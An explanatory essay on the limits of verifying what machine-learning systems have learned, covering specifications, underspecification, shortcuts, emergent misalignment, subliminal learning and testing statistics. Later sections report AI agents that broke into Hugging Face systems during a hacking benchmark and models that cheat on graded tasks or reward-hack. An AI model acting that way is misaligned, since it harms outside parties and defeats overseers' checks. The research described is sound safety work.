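# Why machine-learning systems cannot be fully verified for what they have learned, and what that means for security assurance

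## What does it mean to verify what a system has learned?

A machine-learning system, such as a spam filter or chatbot, is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Verifying a system means establishing that it meets its specification, a description of what it should do. Engineers can build aircraft and show that their chance of failure is extremely low. According to an overview by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, nobody can yet produce similar guarantees for modern machine learning. This is most serious in security, where an attacker may be searching for inputs that make the system fail.

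### A program somebody wrote and a model somebody trained

A hand-written malware detector is a list of rules, for instance that a file counts as malicious if it contains a certain sequence of bytes. An analyst can read the rules and work out what the detector will do with a file that nobody has seen yet. Such programs still have plenty of bugs. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) defines a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification. In a hand-written program, somebody can usually trace that behaviour to a line and change it. For a few programs, among them the CompCert compiler and the operating-system kernel seL4, engineers have proved mathematically that the program conforms to a formal specification. Both the program and the specification were precise texts that they could compare.

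A trained detector has neither text in that form. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides a large dataset for building such detectors, along with models trained on it. The dataset covers 3.2 million files that people had submitted to VirusTotal, which scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. It represents each Windows program as a list of 2,568 numbers, which record such things as header sizes, text strings and details of the digital signature. Each file is labeled malicious or benign. The training data are the 2,626,000 files from the first 52 weeks of collection.

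Training turns these data into parameters, the numbers that make up the model. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes training as gradually adjusting the parameters to make an objective function smaller. The objective function, or training objective, is a formula that gives a large value when the model's answers are often wrong and a small one when they are mostly right. Nobody writes a rule about malware at any point. Anyone who has the finished model can read every parameter, but this is less useful than it sounds. The EMBER2024 detector adds up the scores of many small decision trees, so no single tree determines the verdict. In a neural network, the parameters are weights on connections, and there can be an enormous number of them. Gopher, a language model used in one of the experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), has 280 billion.

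A model could do well on its training data by memorising them, so developers hold some data back for testing. Joyce and colleagues held out the 606,000 files from the last 12 weeks as a test set. Success on this set is evidence of generalisation, meaning correct answers on inputs not used in training. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the released detector catches 94.48% of malicious files when its alarm threshold is set so that 1% of benign files cause a false alarm.

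A respectable test score leaves open what a malware detector has learned to recognise. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) investigated whether malware classifiers learn what a program does or only its incidental traces. The classifier consistently prioritised the traces, which included compiler marks, signs of packing (compression that hides a program's contents), certificate metadata and embedded strings. In the experiments on EMBER data, it relied almost entirely on a single feature that strongly separated malware from harmless programs. None of these traces makes a program harmful, and honest companies pack their software too. The result may not hold for every detector, but a detector can clearly score well on tests while reaching its verdicts for bad reasons.

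### Three specifications

"What the system should do" can mean several things, and researchers at the AI company DeepMind proposed names for them. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) credits Ortega and Maini, writing in 2018, with the distinction between the ideal specification, which is what the designer intended, and the design specification, which is what the designer implements. Rudner and Toner describe a third, the revealed specification, which is the behaviour people observe once the system is in use.

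For the malware detector, the ideal specification is roughly "flag the programs that would harm the user and leave the rest alone". Nobody can write that as a training objective, so Joyce and colleagues used a vote among antivirus products instead. They labeled a file malicious if at least five products with no known ties to one another flagged it, and benign if none flagged it on a re-scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. They discarded the files in between. The procedure is sensible, but a harmful program that every product still misses at the re-scan is labeled benign in the training data. The revealed specification is the pattern of alarms the trained detector produces on a user's network.

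A system's behaviour can depart from its designer's intention in two places. The first is between the ideal and the design specification, where the designer makes a mistake or simplifies, for example by using a label that stands for "antivirus products object" to mean "harmful". When a system exploits such a flaw, Shah and colleagues call it specification gaming. The second is between the design specification and the revealed specification, where the model may go wrong even if the training signal is correct. In one of their examples, a simulated agent received reward only for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the experimenters substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept collecting penalties, although it received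 the penalties as part of its input. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, a term they reserve for systems that stay competent at the wrong task rather than merely break down. A malware detector's reliance on packing belongs in the same gap, whether or not one wants to speak of the detector's "goal". Many different models can fit the same training data and the same tests, a condition researchers call underspecification, and the data alone do not determine which one training produces.

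The revealed specification covers only behaviour that someone has observed, whereas learned behaviour includes the outputs a model would give for every input it could receive, even those nobody has tried. Shah and colleagues similarly note that a system has no unique revealed objective, because the description that fits its behaviour depends on the setting in which one watches it. Someone who watched the agent only with its expert partner would reasonably have described it as visiting spheres in the right order.

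### Four questions under one word

Several activities go by the name of verification. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, define testing as evaluating a system under several conditions and watching for defects. They reserve "verification" for a convincing case that the system will behave properly across a very wide range of conditions, including ones that nobody has tried. Formal verification, the strictest version, is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, separate verification, which compares a system's behaviour with its specification, from validation, which aims to establish that the specification captures what the people concerned want. Security assurance is broader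 than any of these. It is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets its security requirements against a stated attacker.

When a developer says that a model "has been verified", the claim could answer any of four questions.

1. Did the developer carry out the training run as claimed? This is a matter of history: which files went in, with which labels, and whether anybody slipped in others.
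2. Does the model meet a particular formal property? One might demand, for example, that no change to a file's signature fields alone ever turns a malicious verdict into a benign one. Whether that holds is a mathematical question about a fixed set of parameters.
3. Does the property capture the intention? The signature property sounds useful, yet a detector that calls every file benign satisfies it perfectly.
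4. Does the model behave well on the inputs it will meet? That depends on the world as much as on the model, and the world changes after training ends.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes verification as assurance that a system is what its developers claim and also that it meets its specifications. These are separate achievements, though they are easy to confuse. For example, a flawless record of the EMBER2024 training run would show that the labels came from antivirus votes, but not whether the votes were right.

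A result that was correct when measured may also no longer hold if the model's inputs change. Malware evolves, and detectors lose accuracy on files newer than their training data. In EMBER2024, 75 malware families appear at least ten times in the 12 test weeks and never in the training year. The mix of files matters as well. Half the test files are malicious, which is unlikely to be true on an office network. If one file in a thousand there were malicious and the same detector kept its measured rates, then out of a million files it would catch about 945 of the 1,000 malicious ones and raise 9,990 false alarms. More than nine in ten alarms would be false.

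Machine learning differs most from older engineering in validation. Engineers usually write a specification and then build to it, but people often turn to machine learning because they cannot write one. *Safe AI* (2022) observes that data-driven systems do particularly well where a concise specification is difficult or impossible to write, as in translating natural language. Kroll and Berzins note that a trained model's makers define its specification only indirectly, by choosing a dataset and a training objective. They then ask what one is supposed to verify against without an explicit specification. An engineer can answer by listing some properties the system should have, but the list will be partial, and no proof about the model can check the human judgement about what to include.

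### The average input and the worst one

A test score is an average. Write $f(x)$ for the detector's verdict on a file $x$ and $y(x)$ for the correct verdict. The score estimates

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,f(x) \neq y(x)\,],$$

the chance of an error on a file drawn at random from $D$, the distribution that the test files came from. An attacker does not draw files at random. What counts in security is whether the set $A$ of files that the attacker is able to produce contains any $x$ at all with $f(x) \neq y(x)$. A mistake that turns up once in a billion ordinary files hardly moves the average, but it is all that an attacker needs, provided that he can find it.

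The two quantities can differ greatly. Kohli and colleagues show a photograph of a sloth that an image classifier labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 in each pixel, too small to notice, the classifier labels it a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. An input chosen or altered to produce a wrong output is called an adversarial example. The difference can also appear without an attacker. In another experiment they describe, agents that matched human performance on average at navigating mazes failed completely on some surprisingly simple ones. A deliberate search for failures found these mazes, which random sampling almost never did.

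Goodfellow and Papernot argue that testing gives only a lower bound on the number of inputs on which a system fails. If testers find 40 such inputs, they know that at least 40 exist. A security guarantee needs grounds for an upper bound, and more testing of the same kind does not provide them. Goodfellow and Papernot accept that testing on naturally occurring inputs is enough for traditional uses of machine learning. A rare and bizarre mistake is tolerable in a program that sorts holiday photographs, for example.

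EMBER2024, by Joyce and colleagues, includes a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal initially missed. The released detector does substantially worse on these files than on the ordinary test set. This result is still an average over harder files rather than a worst case, because nobody chose the files with this particular detector in mind. An attacker who targeted the detector could degrade its performance further, and how much further depends on access. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit files and see the verdicts. An assurance claim is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind of attacker it covers.

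### What can and cannot be established

Engineers can verify particular properties of a trained model, so it is wrong to say flatly that neural networks "cannot be verified." Kohli and colleagues describe a method that computes a bound on the largest possible violation of a property over a whole set of inputs. If the bound is low enough, no input in that set violates the property, including inputs no one has tried. Such a result is useful, although the method may fail to prove a property that is true.

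No known method can completely establish that a model learned what its makers meant and nothing else. What the makers meant is the ideal specification, which for most tasks of interest does not exist in a form that a proof could use. Showing that the model learned nothing else means accounting for all of its learned behaviour, on every input it could receive. For a toy model, both difficulties can disappear. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are 1,048,576 possible cases, and a team could write down the right answer to each and check them all. No team could do this for a detector that takes 2,568 numbers or a chatbot that takes any text.

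The thesis is about existing methods, so a new method could overturn it, and the date of the evidence matters. In 2021, Rudner and Toner wrote that no widely applicable test protocol or theoretical tool could ensure that the revealed specification matches the ideal one. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues still found that current techniques for proving quantitative safety bounds cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable current models. Kroll and Berzins see more promise in conditional claims that any behaviour a model may have learned will be safe as long as it stays within stated bounds. Making such a claim does not require knowing what the model has learned, but it does depend on the bounds and on assumptions about the world in which the system operates. Kroll and Berzins warn that these assumptions are difficult to validate and often shift.

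## Why does a trained system learn something other than what was intended?

A model can learn behaviour its developers did not want even when every label is correct and the code has no bugs. Many different models can fit the data and pass the tests, a problem called underspecification. The model that training produces depends on its architecture, the order of the examples and the random numbers that set the initial parameters, among other things. Developers mostly choose these for convenience or for a good test score.

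### Counting the functions that fit the data

Take the toy model with 20 yes-or-no features again, this time as a malware detector. Suppose analysts label 1,000 of its $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible inputs, all correctly. A labeling of the whole input space assigns "malicious" or "benign" to every input, and it fits the data if it matches the analysts on their 1,000. Each of the other 1,047,576 inputs can go either way, so the number of labelings that fit is

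$$2^{1{,}048{,}576 - 1{,}000} = 2^{1{,}047{,}576},$$

which has more than 315,000 digits.

Any given input that the analysts did not label is malicious in exactly half of the labelings that fit and benign in the other half. Someone who treated all these labelings as equally likely would learn nothing about that input from the data. A test set does not help. If the analysts label another 1,000 inputs and throw out every labeling that gets any of them wrong, $2^{1{,}046{,}576}$ labelings remain, and they still split evenly on every input outside the 2,000 labeled inputs.

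Real detectors do far better than a coin toss because learning procedures are more likely to produce some labelings than others. They might tend, for example, toward functions that give similar inputs similar answers. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the term inductive bias for all the assumptions built into a model, including its architecture. Without some inductive bias, a model could not generalise. But a bias that leads to right answers on held-out files can still lead to wrong ones on other files.

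Two features are enough to show this. The first is whether a program encrypts the user's documents without permission, and the second is whether it is packed. In the files the analysts collected, every harmful program does both and every harmless program does neither. Classifier A uses only the encryption feature, and classifier B uses only the packing feature.

| File | Encrypts documents | Packed | Correct verdict | Classifier A | Classifier B |
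|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware like that in the data | yes | yes | malicious | malicious | malicious |
| Harmless program like those in the data | no | no | benign | benign | benign |
| Unpacked malware | yes | no | malicious | malicious | benign |
| Packed commercial program | no | yes | benign | benign | malicious |

Both classifiers score 100% on the training set and on any test set from the same source, yet they disagree on 524,288 inputs, half of all possible inputs. More files from that source would not distinguish them, however many were added, but one correctly labeled file from the third or fourth row would rule out B. An attacker who suspected that a detector worked like B could supply such a file by leaving the malware unpacked.

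### Shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues collected many cases of this kind in 2020. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. In their demonstration, a network had to tell pictures of stars from moons. The training images always showed stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: use shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller) or use location. The network used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the objects. Geirhos and colleagues note that no test on images from the original source could have distinguished the three rules.

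They also point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors all over an image, could not have taken this shortcut. It would have learned a different rule from the same data. So whoever picks the architecture influences what a model learns, often without meaning to.

Shortcuts can be hard to foresee. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. Other image classifiers recognised cows on grass but not on a beach, and some relied on patterns almost invisible to people. All of these cues were predictive in the settings the training data came from.

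### The same training, with a different seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that models trained identically on the same data often have different defects, so misleading data is not the whole explanation. They write $\mathcal{F}^*$ for the set of functions whose average loss, a measure of prediction error, is close to the lowest achievable on data from the training distribution $P$. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different members of $\mathcal{F}^*$. A test on data from $P$ can confirm that a model belongs to this set but gives no grounds for choosing one member over another.

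In their main experiments they trained a model several times and changed little except the random seed, the number that fixes the initial parameters or the order of the data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs. They also fine-tuned a much larger model, BiT, 30 times from a single version already trained on 300 million images. They then ran stress tests, which evaluate a model on inputs designed to probe a particular requirement. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in percentage points.

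| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. Their scores on ordinary photographs gave little indication of which copies would do better on pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, another test set, scores varied only about twice as much as on ordinary photographs. Every copy did badly on pixelated images, so underspecification explains why the copies differed but not why their average score was low.

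D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in other fields, though its strength varied. Ten models that detect diabetic eye disease differed more on pictures from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. For ten models that classify skin conditions, most of the variation across skin types could have been sampling noise, with one possible exception. The researchers also trained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. When the resulting models scored how similar two sentences were, some associated occupations with gender much more strongly than others did. The correlation between these associations and American employment figures ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

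A system for predicting acute kidney injury relied to varying degrees on the time of day and on which blood tests doctors had ordered, which both partly reflect hospital routine. In genomics, the researchers swapped closely correlated genetic markers instead of changing the random seed. The resulting 1,000 predictors performed almost the same on British patients but varied far more on others. D'Amour and colleagues regard all of these figures as underestimates, because developers make many arbitrary choices besides the seed.

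In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied whether seeds also affect what an attacker can exploit in small language models with a billion parameters. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it has been trained to refuse. They pretrained three models separately on each of 25 datasets, then ran identical safety training twice from each pretrained model, which produced 150 models. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts.

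Failure rates across prompts correlated at 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 for runs on different data. The choice of dataset mattered more for how often a model failed overall. But a tester who has found the prompts that make one model fail cannot assume that a retrained copy will fail on the same ones, even if it was trained on the same data.

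### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Another kind of example comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported what they describe as the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation. One used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

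When the experimenters placed the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still dodging enemies. Getting the coin and going right had earned identical rewards throughout training, just as encryption and packing had earned identical scores in the toy detector. Langosco and colleagues expect a system to learn a proxy when the proxy is simpler to learn than the real goal or provides feedback more often.

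Calling this a goal needs some justification. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$: either the agent pursues some reward, or it follows a policy with no particular aim. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in a new environment, yet the goal-directed explanation makes its path more probable on average ($p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$). The description of the goal can also be ambiguous. An agent heading for the wall would have behaved much like one heading right, and it took more experiments to favour the second description.

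Success rates can also overstate how well a system has learned the intended goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, the trained agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in the way.

Langosco and colleagues reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, which made the agent much better at pursuing it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level, and their agent could then handle coins placed anywhere. Both groups made these changes knowing which two features they had to separate.

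### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers pretrain a language model to predict text from an enormous collection, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples, partly so that it refuses harmful requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements about harming people. The team called this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions that the original team had picked afterwards for their interesting results. The better estimate is the paper's figure of 6%, from 48 questions registered in advance.

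The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) produced the effect by fine-tuning models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects did not produce it. A model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The effect also appeared under reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer. A score carries very little information, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training draws on something already present in the model. They found an internal pattern of activity that they labeled a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original model induced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment they could measure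 in the model trained on insecure code.

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn either to give bad medical advice or to behave badly in general, because both fit the data. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* showed that a model can learn the narrow version. With an added penalty for changing its behaviour in other domains, the model gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. Without such a constraint, training tends to produce the broad version. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a paper with almost the same title, found that the general solution was measurably more stable and efficient. In a survey registered before the result was known, experts failed to predict that training would produce the broad version, which suggests that the inductive biases favouring it are poorly understood.

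Researchers disagree about how robust the phenomenon is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and in three others on only one of two seeds. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data and suggests that some of it may be an artefact of datasets and evaluation choices. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment appears late in fine-tuning, after the model has mostly learned its task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the task skill.

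A little bad data therefore does not always corrupt a model, but the effect comes and goes with the seed, so a developer cannot rule it out from a single earlier run. Early stopping works only if somebody is measuring the unwanted behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. However, they could predict alignment scores after fine-tuning from the model's internal activity before it, so the outcome depends partly on what the model had already learned.

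### Traits that travel in unrelated data

A reader of the insecure-code dataset could see that something was wrong with it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a stranger effect, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the experiment. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and collect its answers to unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on these answers and ask it about animals. The student can share the teacher's preference even when the fine-tuning data contains only numbers.

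*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) measures the transfer of a trait from a teacher model to its students and partly explains it. The researchers pushed the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction while it generated the training data. Students trained on these data named cats about 20 times as often as the original model did. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher's activity, the trait did not transfer.

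The effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a review, says that it does not appear when they come from different ones. This is probably because many parameter settings reproduce the same numbers, and a student that starts where the teacher started tends to move toward the teacher's setting. The trait also disappears if the standing instructions to the student differ between training and evaluation, according to earlier work described in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026).

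Developers routinely train models on text that other models have written, so this hidden transfer matters beyond the cat and owl examples. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the transfer can survive faithful paraphrasing, and concludes that filtering data by meaning may not be enough to control what a student model inherits. Someone could read every line of such a dataset, find nothing objectionable and still be wrong about what a model will learn from it.

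### Telling a bad objective from a good one that leaves too much open

Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation differ in how the training objective would score the unwanted behaviour. In specification gaming the score is high, which means the objective is at fault. EMBER2024, for example, mislabels malware that every antivirus product misses, and training a detector on more files with the same faulty labels would only reinforce the mistake. In goal misgeneralisation the score is low, which means the objective was right but training never included the cases that would have enforced it. The CoinRun agent gets no reward for running past the coin, so rewriting the reward would not have helped, but training on more varied levels solved the problem.

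Emergent misalignment has elements of both. The experimenters deliberately rewarded insecure code, so the model wrote it as intended. But training neither rewarded nor penalized its remarks about harming people, because the training data contained no questions that would prompt them.

A serious incident in July 2026 raises the same issue. While OpenAI was testing AI agents on a hacking benchmark, many of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Members of METR, an evaluation organisation, spent six days at OpenAI before METR wrote its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to that report, the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the benchmark's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many of them had accidentally been given impossible tasks, which they could pass only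 by cheating, so the benchmark's design was partly at fault. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so a simple misunderstanding is unlikely.

METR did not investigate the earlier incidents during training, and it relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to read the transcripts. Its finding therefore does not establish where the behaviour came from. One hypothesis is that training on faulty, automatically graded tasks teaches models to cheat. In August 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested this by training a version of its model Claude on the worst such tasks they could find. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay that summarises the study second-hand, reports that the model cheated freely on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary version elsewhere, unless the experimenters presented a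 request as something to be graded.

In Betley's experiment the bad behaviour spread to almost any subject, whereas here it mostly stayed within graded tasks. Wang and colleagues found something in between. Their models, which learned to exploit flaws in real coding tasks, became more deceptive but showed no broad misalignment. None of the training objectives specified how far the behaviour should spread, and nobody can yet predict this reliably.

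### Would more data, larger models or a written specification help?

More data of the same kind does not help if the features in question always occur together. BiT had learned from 300 million images, and its copies still varied 19 times as much on altered contrast as on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues likewise concluded that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. More varied data can work very well, as randomising 2% of CoinRun levels did, but only if somebody knows what to vary. A detector with 2,568 input numbers has about 3.3 million pairs of features that might happen to agree in training, not counting combinations of three or more.

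There is some evidence for the argument that the choice of random seed matters less as models get larger. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much language models' word predictions differ when the models are trained with different seeds. Late in training, the larger models became more alike again, but the smaller ones did not. If this trend continued at larger sizes, the choice of seed might eventually stop mattering much. But the measure is an average over text, which can hide larger differences on particular words, and the models agreed less on rare words than on common ones. Models can also agree because they have all learned the same shortcut.

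The evidence on scale is weaker for behaviour closer to security. Chang and colleagues found that the pretraining run had a clear effect in models of 150 million, 300 million and a billion parameters, all tiny by current standards. Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment gets worse with model size, with a correlation of 0.67, and the consistent cases were all in models above 200 billion parameters. None of these studies retrained a frontier model from scratch several times, which would be extremely expensive, so it is unknown how much the behaviour of the largest systems depends on chance.

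A developer can also write down how a model should behave, which is useful because evaluators can then compare the model with the text. However, the text influences the model only through training or instructions, and either way the model has to generalise to situations the text does not mention. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the closest experimental evidence, fine-tuned a model on artificial documents meant to implant a belief that would stop reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system) from leading to wider misalignment. Behavioural tests suggested that the model had adopted the belief, but reward hacking still increased its misalignment. Changing the prompts used in training did reduce the effect. The experiment tested one implanted belief rather than a full specification, so it justifies caution about relying on written specifications but does not refute the approach.

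Requirements that developers can state precisely are easier to meet. When D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs, the model did just as well on the ordinary test, so a better-behaved model with the same accuracy had been available all along. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, recommend turning each requirement into a stress test and then adjusting the training until the model passes. They add that developers usually have to repeat this process because both the requirements and the world keep changing. In the language experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, performance on one stress test was usually a poor guide to performance on another, so a model that passes all the existing tests may still fail a new one.

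## How much can testing show?

If a model passes thousands of tests without a failure, simple statistics can put a likely upper limit on its failure rate. The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use. This can be roughly true when the inputs come from ordinary users, but not when an attacker chooses them.

### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the chance that the model fails on an input drawn at random from $D$, the distribution of inputs it will meet in use. If the tests are independent draws from $D$, the model passes all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. A model with a high failure rate would need remarkable luck to do this. The usual convention is to rule out every value of $p$ that would have given a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives satisfies

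$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The first approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and the second because $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. If $n$ independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about $3/n$, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 failures in 10,000. If a chatbot answers 10 million queries a day, its developer therefore cannot rule out 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million clean tests. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests alone give no reason to think so.

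This is consistent with Goodfellow and Papernot's argument that testing gives only a lower bound on the number of inputs that make a system fail. The rule of three limits how often such inputs turn up in random draws from $D$, not how many exist.

The tests also have to be independent, and the grader has to recognise failures. Ten thousand rewordings of 100 questions may provide little more evidence than 100 tests. If the grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to $6/n$. The grader can't detect some failures at all, such as when a model misses malware that EMBER2024 mislabels as benign.

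### Very small failure rates

Engineers faced this problem in aircraft software long before chatbots existed. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a common aviation requirement of fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. It notes that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this requirement would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each of which adds to the risk.

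In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system allowed a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in $10^{10}$ hours. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. To show by the rule of three that the failure rate is this low, they would have to test for three times as long without a failure.

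Developers fix faults as they appear, which makes a program more reliable, but the gains shrink as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units as total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. Nearly twelve times as much testing produced less than a fourfold improvement, because testers tend to find the frequent faults first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement in another program, on the generous assumption that the trend would continue perfectly. Developers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and the last would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

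Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be another long run without failures. Retraining a model is a more drastic change than correcting a line of code, so one version's record of running without failures is weak evidence about the next version.

Another idea is to run three separately written versions of a program and take a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same execution only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini say one reason is that some inputs are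 harder than others for everybody. Trained models would probably have the same problem, since even the separately pretrained models that Chang and colleagues compared tended to fail on the same prompts.

### How much comes from prior confidence

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate the chance that a program will run for a further time $t$ after running for a time $t_0$ without failure. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, they obtain

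$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. The same formula works for queries instead of hours. After 10,000 clean tests, a chatbot would have roughly a one in a thousand chance of getting through its first 10 million queries without a failure. This is a pessimistic way to represent ignorance, because it gives no weight to the possibility that the program is perfect.

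An observer with good reasons to trust the program can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons. In one of their examples, an observer who wants a median time to failure of $10^6$ hours but is willing to test for only $10^3$ hours essentially has to believe the $10^6$ figure before testing begins. A developer's track record helps less than one might expect. If a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and one knew nothing about it beforehand, the estimated chance of another success is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After five successes, the estimated chance that the next product falls short is still one in seven.

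Testing can measure how safe self-driving cars are, but it can require a very large amount of driving. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its baseline. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take the same fleet about 500 years and 11 billion miles. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

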